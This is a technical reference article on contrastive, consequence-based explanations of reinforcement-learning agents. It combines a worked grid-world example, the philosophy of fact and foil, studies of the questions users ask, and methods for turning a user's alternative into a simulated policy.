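# Contrastive explanations of reinforcement-learning agents by expected consequences

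## Reinforcement-learning agents and the question "why this rather than that?"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring in the most numerical reward over time. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, healthcare and autonomous driving among its successes, but also note that the neural networks inside most current agents make the reasons for any single decision hard to recover. Contrastive explanation by expected consequences is one way to supply those reasons. A user asks why the agent did one thing rather than another, and the system works out what would probably follow from each and reports the difference.

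A Markov decision process is the standard description of the agent's problem. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward function that gives a number for each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the learned policy is the one the agent has when training ends. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

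G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each further step. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. At γ = 0.9, a reward on the twelfth step has about 31% of the weight of the same reward on the first step.

The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect on average from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A common algorithm, Q-learning, estimates action values by repeated small corrections. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule:

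Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate towards the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Once trained, the agent takes the available action with the highest value. The update rule combines the bonus for arriving, the penalty for an accident and the penalty for a detour into a single number, without recording how much each contributed.

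### A small example

The following example adapts the grid world in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), where an agent crosses from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, some traps and a monster. This version leaves out the monster and sets specific reward values. The agent receives +10 for reaching the goal, −20 for hitting a trap, which ends the run, −0.5 for each forest tile and −0.1 for each step. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

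The agent first moves Up, taking a 12-step route that crosses three forest tiles and has no danger. The user had expected it to move Right first, taking an 8-step route with a 5% chance of slipping into a trap on each of the last three steps.

The Up route always yields a total of 10 − 12 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.5 = 7.30. The Right route has four possible outcomes, and its action value is the average of their totals, weighted by probability.

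| Outcome on the Right route | Probability | Total reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips into a trap on step 6 | 0.0500 | −20.6 | −1.030 |
| Slips into a trap on step 7 | 0.0475 | −20.7 | −0.983 |
| Slips into a trap on step 8 | 0.0451 | −20.8 | −0.939 |
| Reaches the goal on step 8 | 0.8574 | 9.2 | 7.888 |
| Expected total | | | about 4.94 |

So Up is worth 7.30, and Right is worth about 4.94 if the agent keeps to the user's route after the first step. If it instead stepped right once and then went back to its own policy, it could turn round, lose two steps and still collect 7.10. The agent's stored value for "Right" may therefore have little to do with the route the user had in mind.

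Suppose the user now asks why the agent went Up rather than Right. "Because Up had the higher value" is true but uninformative. The user could already see that the agent preferred Up, and 7.30 against 4.94 only restates that preference in units that mean little to the user. The immediate rewards don't help either, since the first step gives a reward of −0.1 on both routes. Even the ranking depends on γ, a setting the user never sees. With γ at 0.9 and the traps unchanged, Right would have the higher value, at about 2.01 against at most 1.84 for Up, wherever the forest tiles lie. Van der Waa and colleagues say the problem is that the agent has only numerical rewards and its grid coordinates to work with, and no concept of a trap or a pursuer from which to build a reason.

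### Fact and foil

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, began his 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government's failure to stock food reserves. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why it struck India rather than another country.

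The fact is the event that happened, and the foil is the alternative. The foil is often unstated, as in the famine case, but it determines which causes are worth mentioning. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. An invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979, but only if Oxford did not also invite him. His wish to be among good friends does not explain the choice, since he had good friends in both places.

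A contrastive explanation can be short because it leaves out whatever the two options share. Both routes in the grid head for the same goal with the same penalty per step, so the explanation doesn't need to mention the goal or the penalty. If the user's foil had been a third route that was longer than Up but avoided the forest, the explanation could have left out the traps too and focused on the length of the detour.

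Not all philosophers accept that contrastive questions are special. One rival view answers them in two steps, first explaining the fact on its own and then observing that the fact ruled out the foil. Lipton objects that, on this view, any explanation that works against one incompatible foil must work against every other, which is false. High altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won a race, but not why Johnson rather than Williams did, if Williams also runs well at altitude. The objection seems strong, and it applies directly to an agent that could have taken any of several routes.

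Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and brought this literature to computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. His first finding is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not just why P happened. He adds that they rarely want the complete cause and usually settle for one or two, and that a probability alone satisfies them less than a cause does. By that standard, "a 14% chance of ending in a trap" is a weaker answer than one that also mentions that the last three tiles are slippery and beside traps.

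Lipton's test works most smoothly with two actual cases to compare, such as India this year and India last year. A user who asks about a route the agent didn't take has only one. Miller's formal treatment, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), separates the two situations. "Why P rather than Q?" contrasts a fact with a hypothetical foil, while "Why P but Q?" compares two things that both happened. The question about Up and Right is of the first kind. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself in a nearby possible world, which nobody can observe. With a simulated agent, unlike a person, we can run the simulator twice from the same state with a different policy each time, though the comparison is only as good as the simulator.

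A harder problem is that consequences come after the action, so they cannot have caused it. The traps on the Right route explain the agent's choice only through its training. Runs that ended in a trap lowered the values of the actions leading there, so the agent now avoids those actions. If an agent's values did not reflect the traps and it went Up for an unrelated reason, a system that simulated both routes would still report the traps. Its report would describe the grid correctly but give the wrong reason for the agent's choice.

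Lipton also left open what to do when several differences favor opposite choices. In the grid, for example, the forest and the four extra steps count against Up, while the traps count against Right, so an answer has to include some account of how one side outweighs the other.

### Other replies to the same question

A system can respond to "why Up rather than Right?" without mentioning the future. One common way is to show which parts of the current state influenced the decision. When the state is an image, the result is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. One version that Saulières describes blurs small patches of the image and measures how much the agent's output changes; the patches that change it most are treated as the most important. On the grid, such a map might highlight the traps. The user could conclude that the traps mattered to the decision, but not what the agent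 expected to happen near them. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) cites work questioning whether methods of this kind faithfully represent an agent's internal reasoning, and earlier studies in which end-users found saliency maps of agents hard to understand.

Another way to answer is with a counterfactual state, a changed situation in which the agent would have chosen the foil. Huber and colleagues define the task as finding, for a given state s and desired action a′, a state s′ that differs from s as little as possible and in which the policy picks a′. In their example from the Atari game Pacman, the agent does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not recognise the shortest path. When the ghost is removed, the agent takes the fastest path, which suggests that the ghost was the reason. The equivalent for the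 grid would be "with no traps beside the last three tiles, I would have gone Right". This explanation identifies a feature that changes the decision, but the user still has to guess what the agent stood to gain or lose.

An answer by expected consequences keeps the state the same and changes the action. In the grid example, the agent might say, "Going Right would get me to the goal four steps sooner and keep me out of the forest, but I would end up in a trap about one time in seven." This report covers answers of this third kind.

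The two kinds of hypothetical answer are easy to confuse because researchers call both "counterfactual". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library whose methods all search for counterfactual states, but its introductory example describes a consequence. In it, a walking robot justifies turning left by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight ahead. The robot's surroundings stay the same and only its action differs. A counterfactual state for the same robot would be a floor without the hole, on which it walks straight ahead.

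### Origins and size of the field

The idea predates current agents. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explained policies by filling in sentence templates, and computed the smallest set of filled templates that completely justifies the policy's choice. They applied the technique to advising undergraduates on their courses and to helping people with dementia wash their hands, and tested the course advice on students.

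Hayes and Shah (2017), who worked on robots, answered fixed types of question about a policy. Their method uses classifiers to turn each state into a list of true statements, then searches for combinations of statements that tend to accompany a given action. On the grid, it might produce "I go Up when there is a wall to my left". Van der Waa and colleagues called this work pioneering but objected that it covers what the agent does but not why, and that the overview of statements and actions grows too large to follow in bigger problems. Their 2018 method also translates states into readable statements, but it builds a second policy from the user's question and simulates both policies, so the answer can list outcomes that only one of them leads to.

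Explainable reinforcement learning has since become a sizeable field. The survey by Saulières, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, 238 of them directly in the field. It lists 176 works that explain a whole policy (global explanations), 90 that explain a single action (local explanations) and 13 that explain a sequence of actions; some works fall into more than one category. Among the works on single actions, 54 explain by the importance of features in the state, including 32 on saliency maps and only 5 on counterfactual states. Another 31 explain by expected outcomes.

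The 31 papers are not the whole literature on consequences. Saulières includes the 2009 work on templates among them but puts the 2018 paper by van der Waa and colleagues in the small group on sequences. Gajcin and Dusparic class the same paper as a local explanation that contrasts outcomes. Both labels are defensible, since the method starts from one state and compares what whole policies do from there. A more serious limit is that only 55 of the 238 papers include a user study, so most offer no direct test of whether their explanations help the people who read them.

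## What users ask an agent, and which questions consequences can answer

Van der Waa and colleagues knew that users can ask an agent how long it will take to reach its goal, or why it keeps going round in a loop, but they set such questions aside. They believed that people who are not experts in reinforcement learning mostly want to know what consequences the agent expects from its behaviour and whether it rates them as good or bad. They offered no evidence for this belief, which matters because a system that predicts consequences helps only people whose questions are about consequences.

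### The forms a question can take

The table lists the common forms of question, with examples from the grid. In the grid, Up starts a safe 12-step route through a forest, and Right starts an 8-step route past traps.

| Form | Example | What predicted consequences contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Why did you go Up? | An answer, once someone supplies the foil |
| Why this and not that? | Why did you go Up rather than Right? | An answer, if the same consequences also shaped the agent's choice |
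| Why this strategy and not that one? | Why go up and then right, instead of right to the wall and then up? | An answer on the same condition, from simulating both policies |
| What happens if? | What happens if you go Right? | An answer, with no comparison needed |
| When will you do it? | When do you go Up? | Nothing, because the user wants the conditions for the action |
| How likely is success, and how long will it take? | Will you reach the goal, and in how many steps? | An answer, from roll-outs of one policy |
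| Why can't you? | Why can't you go Left? | Part of an answer |

"Why did you go Up?" can mean two different things. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) discuss the question in *Explainable Planning* for AI planners, programs that search an explicit model for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In a long plan, the user may not see what an action is for. In their example, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand would peak in the evening, when the network would no longer have the flexibility to make the change. A good answer names the evening peak and doesn't need a foil. In a short plan, the purpose is usually plain, and the user more likely means "I would have done something else". Fox and colleagues also warn against the reply "because it got me closer to the goal", which states the obvious.

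Even when the user names an alternative, the system has to work out what the user would count as better. Fox and colleagues point out that one plan may be longer but cheaper than another, and the question may not show whether the user cares about time or money. Someone who asks why Up is quicker than Right is mistaken, since Up takes four more steps. The useful reply is that the agent maximises total reward, and each step reduces that total by only 0.1. Fox and colleagues accept such a reply as long as the agent's choice is better by the agent's own measure.

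They also think it is usually enough to show that the agent's plan is no worse than the user's. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) sets the same standard. This seems right for justifying a choice, but if the two plans are equally good, comparing them can't explain why the agent chose one over the other.

What-if questions are of two kinds, which need different simulations. "What happens if you go Right?" is about a different action, so the system simulates the foil from the current state. "What would you do if there were a trap in the forest?" is about how the agent would act in a different situation under the same learned policy. A roll-out can also answer this second kind, but only if the transition model is accurate for situations the agent may never have encountered in training.

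The 2018 method excludes questions about time and the chance of success, but these should be fairly easy to answer, because every simulated run records how many steps the agent took and whether it reached the goal. Enough runs of the two routes would show that Up always reaches the goal, in 12 steps, and that Right reaches it about 86% of the time, in 8 steps.

Fox and colleagues give two possible answers to the question "Why can't you do that?" Either the present state prevents the action, as when a wall blocks a step to the left, or the action is possible but would make the goal unreachable. Only the second answer describes a consequence. It is hard to establish because the system has to show that every continuation fails. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) treats unsolvable problems as a separate class of planning question from those about alternative choices and about how good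 a plan is. For a learning agent, a thousand failed roll-outs would show only that one policy fails, not that the task is impossible.

Simulation can't answer some why-questions, even when they have a clear foil. Suppose the agent paces back and forth between two tiles, and the user asks why it doesn't walk on to the goal. Comparing the simulated consequences would show that walking on brings more reward. A developer could see from this that something had gone wrong, but not the cause, which lies in training, perhaps in too little exploration. Similarly, a user who asks why the penalty is 20 points for a trap and half a point for a forest tile is asking about a decision by the designer.

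Consequences can partly answer questions about rules. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses under twenty rules, each with a penalty for breaking it. For example, putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three carries a 7-point penalty. To explain an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and reports any broken rule as an undesirable consequence. This works because breaking a rule carries a penalty. If a designer instead enforces a rule by removing the forbidden action from the agent's options, a simulation will show no penalty. The user doesn't learn why the rule exists in either case.

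Questions about other people's intentions are also difficult to answer with consequences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) distinguishes explanations that cite the agent's immediate reaction to its input, its current goal, its prediction of what others intend, and its belief about what others expect of it. A robot that waits at a door because it expects someone to come through has a reason of the third kind. A roll-out might show the collision that waiting avoids, but it would not show the prediction about the person, which is inside the transition model and may be what the user was asking about.

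### Answers that give conditions

The answer to "When do you go Up?" is a description of the states in which the agent goes Up. Hayes and Shah (2017) built their system for such queries in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. It works with hand-written conditional logic and with policies from reinforcement learning, with or without neural networks.

The system looks for the shortest logical formula that picks out the states where the agent takes the action, based on a list of true statements about each state. It uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying such formulas. Suppose the agent goes Up whenever there is a wall on its left, and only then, whether or not there is a forest beside it. The forest makes no difference, so the algorithm drops it, and a sentence template puts the remaining condition into words.

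A user who asked "Why didn't you go Right?" would likewise be told that the agent goes Right only when there is no wall on its left. This describes the policy correctly but leaves out the traps. But conditions have an advantage with the pacing agent, because "I go Left when the forest is on my left" and "I go Right when the wall is on my left" would together reveal the loop. Hayes and Shah claim that their descriptions help non-experts diagnose faults.

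Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended this approach to teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its own surroundings. Users can ask when certain agents complete a task, why they don't complete it under given conditions, and what the agents do after it. The system runs the team through many simulated episodes and draws a diagram for each one, with points for tasks and arrows for the order in which the agents completed them. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

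For a "Why not" query, the system compares the user's conditions with the cases in which the agents completed the task, and reports the smallest set of missing conditions. In the paper's example, a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done. The answer is that task B may need to be completed first, with "may" used because the episodes did not establish the order.

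Such an answer leaves out what would go wrong if the agents tried C early. B may open a door on the way to C, in which case the missing condition is a real obstacle and the answer is a good one. But the agents may be able to do C first and have simply learned not to. The system would still give B as a possible requirement, because the episodes would look the same either way. Simulating the team doing C first could distinguish the two cases.

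Boggess and colleagues tested the answers on 21 people recruited through university mailing lists. Participants saw explanations of a rescue mission with four robots and four tasks, then predicted what the robots would do. Each person used both the new method and a baseline that applied Hayes and Shah's approach to each robot separately and merged the results, and answered two questions per query type with each method. Participants got significantly more right with the new method on all three types. The effect sizes (the average gain divided by its standard deviation) were very large, at 2.16 for "When", 2.96 for "Why not" and 2.69 for "What". Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction and trust.

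The baseline was weak because it did not account for how the robots depended on each other. The result is good evidence for modelling the team as a whole, but it doesn't show whether missing conditions serve users better than consequences, because nobody was shown an answer that gave consequences. Scale may also be a problem. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the "When" explanations came to 153 conditions, all uncertain.

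### What people ask when someone records it

Participants in that study answered questions the researchers had written, so it can't show what they would have asked on their own. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) instead listened to people think aloud as they tried to make sense of a player's decisions. They recruited 20 undergraduates who played StarCraft, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time, and excluded computer science students. The students worked in pairs, watching a 16-minute replay. The researchers told them that the player they were studying was an AI with some flaws, although both players in the replay were human professionals.

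A companion study, *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), looked at how 16 professional commentators explained the game at ten professional matches. The researchers sorted 1,024 of the commentators' explanations by the question each one implicitly answered.

| Type of question | Penney and colleagues: 202 questions spoken by students | Dodge and colleagues: 1,024 explanations by commentators |
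|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what did the player do? | 148 (73%) | 595 (58%) |
| What could happen? | 16 (8%) | 376 (37%) |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 (7%) | 27 (3%) |
| How does one do this? (rules, general strategy) | 9 (4%) | 233 (23%) |
| How good was that action? | 8 (4%) | 112 (11%) |
| Why didn't the player do something? | 7 (3%) | 6 (under 1%) |

The commentators' percentages add up to more than 100 because one explanation could answer several questions.

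Both teams found the shortage of why-questions surprising. Lim and Dey had earlier found that "Why" explanations were the most requested, with about 19% of 250 participants asking for one. The student figures are uneven. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and a single pair asked 13 of the 21 that began with why. Leaving that pair out lowers the share of why-questions from 10% to 7%, so it does not explain the shortage. A more serious limitation is that the students were talking to each other while following a crowded screen. They had no agent to question, and much of what they needed was to find out what was going on.

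Dodge and colleagues suggest that the commentators explained so few choices because an expert audience may have expected most of the moves, and because live commentary leaves little time to connect a past event with a future one. They also noticed that commentators often described what a player had just done and then what could come of it instead. This is close to an explanation by expected consequences, though usually without the foil. It gives some indirect support to van der Waa and colleagues' belief, although the commentators were choosing what to tell an audience.

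The largest collection concerns household robots. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing chores, and gathered 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. The most common were about details of how the robot carried out the task (21.4%), what it was capable of (12.6%) and how well it had performed (10.7%). Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question. Questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical situations and how it made sure its actions were correct had the highest average ratings, while why-questions had the second-lowest of the twelve categories.

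These results only partly fit the 2018 belief. People do seem to care about what would happen, especially if something went wrong, but they more often imagine a changed situation than a changed action. The setting may have reduced the number of why-questions, because the videos came from demonstrations and only a few of the written reports described failures, so participants had little reason to be puzzled. However, the instructions asked for questions that would make the robot explain itself, which should have encouraged why-questions. Novices asked more about simple facts, while people who knew robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions.

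Why-questions seem to come mainly from surprise. In Penney and colleagues' recordings, about half of them followed an unexpected event or the absence of an expected one. One student noticed a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent them to fight. Five of the ten pairs of students asked no why-questions, and two of those pairs remarked that the play was standard. Contrastive explanation may therefore answer a minority of questions, but users ask those questions when the agent's behaviour differs from what they expected.

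### The unstated foil

The student who asked about the idle army made the foil clear, but many users don't. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom Merhout and Inclezan quote, held that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) separates foils that the user states from those that the question only implies or partly specifies. "Why is this action not in the plan?" specifies the foil only partly, because any plan containing the action would fit. In "Why this plan?", the implied foil is every other possible plan.

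A system given only the question "Why did you go Up?" has to choose an alternative to compare Up with. Merhout and Inclezan use not performing the action as the foil, while the sample explanations in van der Waa and colleagues' survey used the second-best action or policy. Not giving a nurse a particular shift is a fairly definite alternative, but not going Up on the grid leaves three other directions and every route that could follow from them.

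The answer depends on which alternative the system assumes the user meant. If it assumes the whole route to the right, it will cite the 14% risk of ending in a trap. If it assumes a single step to the right, after which the agent returns to its own policy, the only drawback is two wasted steps, which lower the total from 7.30 to 7.10. But the user may have been wondering why the agent didn't walk round the forest. If that detour takes 30 steps and avoids the traps, its total is 7.00, and the correct answer is that it is 18 steps longer.

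All three answers are true of the grid, so a user who gets the wrong one cannot easily tell. A user who had the detour in mind and is told about traps may well conclude that the detour has traps. A simple precaution is to name the assumed foil in the reply ("rather than going right along the wall"), so that the user can object if it is wrong.

The system can then let the user try again. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a framework in which users add formal questions one at a time, each narrowing the alternative, until they get the comparison they wanted. This takes time and assumes that people can tell when an answer doesn't address their question. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* argues that the system has to guide what people can ask, because the alternatives they might consider are potentially infinite. A menu of foils would remove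 the need to guess which one a user means, but it would only help users whose foil is listed.

Penney and colleagues suggest that a system able to recognise unexpected behaviour could predict when users will want to know why. The same ability would help identify the foil, the alternative a user would put after "rather than", since this is usually what the user expected. The system would then need a model of the particular user's expectations, because an experienced player and a newcomer can ask about the same move in the same words with different alternatives in mind.

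## Turning the user's alternative into a policy

A user who asks why the agent didn't "go right until the wall, then up" has described what to do in only a few situations. To predict what would follow, a simulator needs an action for every state the run might reach. A list of eight moves would be enough only if nothing on the grid happened by chance. The agent can slip, and in the original grid of van der Waa and colleagues, a monster also starts moving towards the agent once the agent enters the area with the traps. "Until the wall" is a condition to check on each tile, not a number of moves, and the instruction doesn't specify what the agent should do afterwards.

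The system therefore has to turn the foil into a policy, and how it chooses the actions the user didn't specify determines which consequences it presents.

### Adding a bonus to the learned values

Van der Waa and colleagues fill the gaps with what the agent already knows. An agent trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest value, so raising the value of the user's action is enough to change its behaviour. The foil policy uses these values:

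F(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

Q is the learned action value, and B is a bonus for the actions the user asked about. In the example, "Right" should get a bonus large enough to raise its value above that of the agent's preferred action. Where a classifier detects a wall on the right, "Up" should get the bonus instead. Where the bonus is negligible, the agent follows its learned policy.

To find B, the system simulates the user's course with the transition model and gives a reward b each time the agent takes the action that the user wanted. It then trains B on these rewards like any other value function. Only one action earns a reward in each state, which shortens the training. Four parameters control the result:

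- ε is a number above 0 that sets how far the user's action should rise above the agent's own choice.
- σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. The system multiplies the bonus by w = exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance between the present state and the simulated one. This weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ.
- n is the number of simulated steps. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend at least 3σ, since the bonus is close to zero beyond that.
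- γ′ is the foil's own discount factor, which sets how much later bonuses count. With γ′ near 1, the agent may put off the user's action if that lets it perform the action more often later. With γ′ = 0, according to van der Waa and colleagues, the agent has to take the user's action as long as it is near the start.

The rule for n equates distance with number of steps. This works for an agent that walks steadily away from its starting point, but an agent that circles can stay within σ for any number of steps.

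Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for using a bonus instead of forcing the agent to obey. The agent can still choose a different action if it brings more reward in the long run, and the simulated behaviour still comes from the agent's own way of selecting actions. This helps a user who wants to know how the agent would carry out a rough suggestion, but it is a drawback for one who has a particular route in mind, because the agent may leave it.

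### The bonus formula as printed

The 2018 paper gives this formula for the reward b:

b = (γ′/γ) × w × [R(s, foil) − R(s, fact)] × (1 + ε)

R is the immediate reward for an action in state s. The formula fails on the running example because the first step carries a penalty of 0.1 whether the agent goes Up or Right. The bracketed term is therefore zero, and so is the bonus, whatever the value of ε. There are no later bonuses to add, so Right keeps its learned value and the agent still goes Up.

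When the user's action has the lower immediate reward, the bonus becomes a penalty. On the sixth and seventh steps of the Right route, the agent has a 5% chance of losing 20 points, so the expected immediate reward is −1.1. A safe step back would give −0.1. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives −1.1 times the weight w, which pushes the agent away from the user's route. Increasing ε should favour the user's action more strongly, but here it makes the penalty larger.

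The ratio of discount factors causes another problem. At γ′ = 0 the ratio is zero, so every bonus is zero and the foil policy is identical to the learned one, even though this setting should force the agent to take the user's action. A smaller error is that the fact is defined as the action the agent chose at the start instead of the one it would choose in the simulated state.

The text of the paper states the correct requirement, which is that the foil value of the user's action must exceed the learned value of the agent's own choice. B therefore has to be larger than Q(s, fact) − Q(s, foil), the gap in action values. Immediate rewards can't measure this gap, because most of what is wrong with going Right happens several steps later. The following repair is this reference's own and does not come from van der Waa and colleagues:

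b = w × [Q(s, fact) − Q(s, foil)] × (1 + ε)

Here the fact is the action the learned policy would take in the simulated state s. The ratio of discount factors no longer appears, and the system uses γ′ only when training B.

Suppose the agent had to finish the user's route once it had started. It would then value Right at 4.94, and the gap to Up would be 7.30 − 4.94 = 2.36. With ε = 0.1 the bonus is 2.60, which raises Right to 7.54, above the 7.30 for Up. If the agent can turn round after one step, it values Right at 7.10, so the gap is only 0.20 and a bonus of 0.22 raises Right to 7.32. In both cases the agent takes the first step to the right.

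Van der Waa and colleagues don't report any values from running their construction, so readers can't tell whether the mistakes are only in the printed formula or also in the program.

### How far the bonus reaches

At the start w is 1, so the repaired bonus is always large enough there. Further away it may not be. Suppose later bonuses don't count (γ′ = 0) and the agent prefers its own action to the user's by the same gap G in every state. The user's action then wins at distance d if

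w × G × (1 + ε) > G

G cancels out, so the size of the gap makes no difference. Substituting exp(−(d/σ)²) for w and solving for d gives

d < σ √ln(1 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, the foil holds only within about 0.31σ of the starting point. It holds as far as σ only if ε is above 1.72.

On the grid, someone might set σ to 8 tiles because the user's route has eight steps. With ε = 0.1, the bonus then works for about 2.5 tiles. If the agent can turn back, it takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and follows its own route, arriving after 18 steps with a total of 6.70. The user learns that the suggestion adds six steps, but nothing about the traps. To keep the agent on the user's route through the sixth step, the first slippery one, σ must exceed 16 tiles, and the rule for n then requires about 49 simulated steps. Keeping σ at 8 and raising ε to 0.5 would also work and would require about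 half as many simulated steps.

At γ′ = 0, the repaired construction makes the agent obey the user within a certain distance and follow its learned policy beyond it. Together, ε and σ set that distance and have no other effect. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action returns to the learned policy all at once. The return is gradual, as Van der Waa and colleagues describe it, only if the agent picks its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their values.

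When γ′ is above zero, bonuses from later steps can keep the agent on the user's route for longer, but they also give it a reason to collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose σ is 3 tiles, γ′ is 0.95, the simulation runs for nine steps and the gap is the same in every state. Walking steadily to the right earns about 2.9 times the first bonus in total, while pacing between the first two tiles earns about 4.1 times, because the weight is largest at the starting tile. A foil policy trained to collect these bonuses could therefore learn to pace, which is not what the user suggested.

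### Forcing the user's actions

A simpler method is to force a single action, here the user's, and then follow the learned policy for a set number of steps, as Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) do in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. This needs no extra training and matches the definition of an action value.

But the agent often undoes the forced action at the next step. A policy that doesn't choose to go right from the first tile usually won't choose it from the second either, so the agent turns round. If one step can undo an action, a well-trained agent can go back and continue as before. The action's value is then lower than the best action's by at most the reward lost in going there and back. On the grid this loss is 0.20, however dangerous the user's route is further on.

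A single forced action is more informative when the agent can't undo it, or when the harm comes quickly. A car that accelerates towards a slow vehicle may hit it before the policy can brake. On the grid, a forced step into a trap would end the run. But when the user asks about a strategy, forcing one action usually shows only the consequences of a short detour.

Forcing the agent to follow a whole sequence of actions avoids this. Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a user who expected the agent to go up when it went down. Saulières places their method in a group that simulates the user's action or sequence and then the agent's own policy. A fixed sequence works as long as nothing unexpected happens. If the agent slips onto a different tile, "right, right, right, up" may lead it into a wall.

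*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers several ways to describe a longer alternative. The system uses large language models to interpret questions about a trained agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. In one example, the user asks what would happen if pump 1 ran at 2.5 volts. The system holds that voltage for 200 seconds, or ten control steps, and then returns control to the learned policy.

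Users can also describe a style of behaviour. For "more conservative", the system smooths the agent's actions using this formula:

new action = previous new action + α × (agent's action − previous new action)

With α = 0.3, each action moves only 30% of the way from the previous one towards what the agent would have done. Values of α above 1 produce "aggressive" behaviour. Setting α gives a vague request a definite meaning, although a different α would also count as conservative and might have different consequences.

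The most flexible option is to write a new policy in code. When a user asks why the agent isn't a simple on-off controller, a language model writes one, a second model checks that it matches the request, and a third suggests corrections if something goes wrong. Kim and colleagues tried ten such requests seven times each, allowing up to ten attempts per request. The correcting model substantially reduced failures; without it, the system often got stuck repeating the same error. It is less certain that the code did what a user would have meant, because another language model judged this.

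On the grid, a policy of this kind needs only one rule, which is to go Up if there is a wall on the right and Right otherwise. This policy still works after the agent slips, and it reproduces the user's whole route, including the 14% chance of ending in a trap. It is better than the 2018 construction for an instruction this clear. The learned policy is still needed when the rule doesn't cover a state or the user doesn't care what happens next.

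Kim and colleagues say that earlier counterfactual methods typically change the action at a single time step. Amitai and colleagues' method does this, but the 2018 construction can follow the user's suggestion for many steps.

### Planning again under a constraint

Planning researchers treat the foil as a condition the new plan must meet. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) translate the user's question into a constraint, which can require an action, forbid it, replace it with another at a given point, or change its order or timing. They add the constraint to the planning problem and run the same planner again. The user then compares the new plan with the original.

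This method suits foils that only rule something out. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. In the largest group, 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan rather than not in it. These questions include no alternative action for a bonus to favour or a simulator to force, but a planner can look for a plan without the original action.

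Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, which deliver two pallets in about 20.0 time units. After preparing the last shelf, Tom moves on to the next one for no obvious reason. When the planner has to leave this move out, the new plan takes 23.5 units, because Tom is standing where Jerry needs to go and has to deliver the second pallet himself. The comparison shows that Tom moves to make way for Jerry.

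Requiring an action works less well. If the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner sends him there to prepare it and then continues much as before. The new plan takes 23.0 units and never uses the prepared shelf. This is equivalent to stepping right and turning back, since the planner meets the constraint with the shortest plan it can find.

Krarup and colleagues therefore offer a stricter constraint, under which the required action must contribute to a goal through a chain of later actions. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.0 units, Tom prepares shelf 4, puts a pallet down there, and picks it up again before taking it to its destination. This makes the shelf part of the chain, but the detour is still unnecessary. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that ruling out every such detour would require a much longer search.

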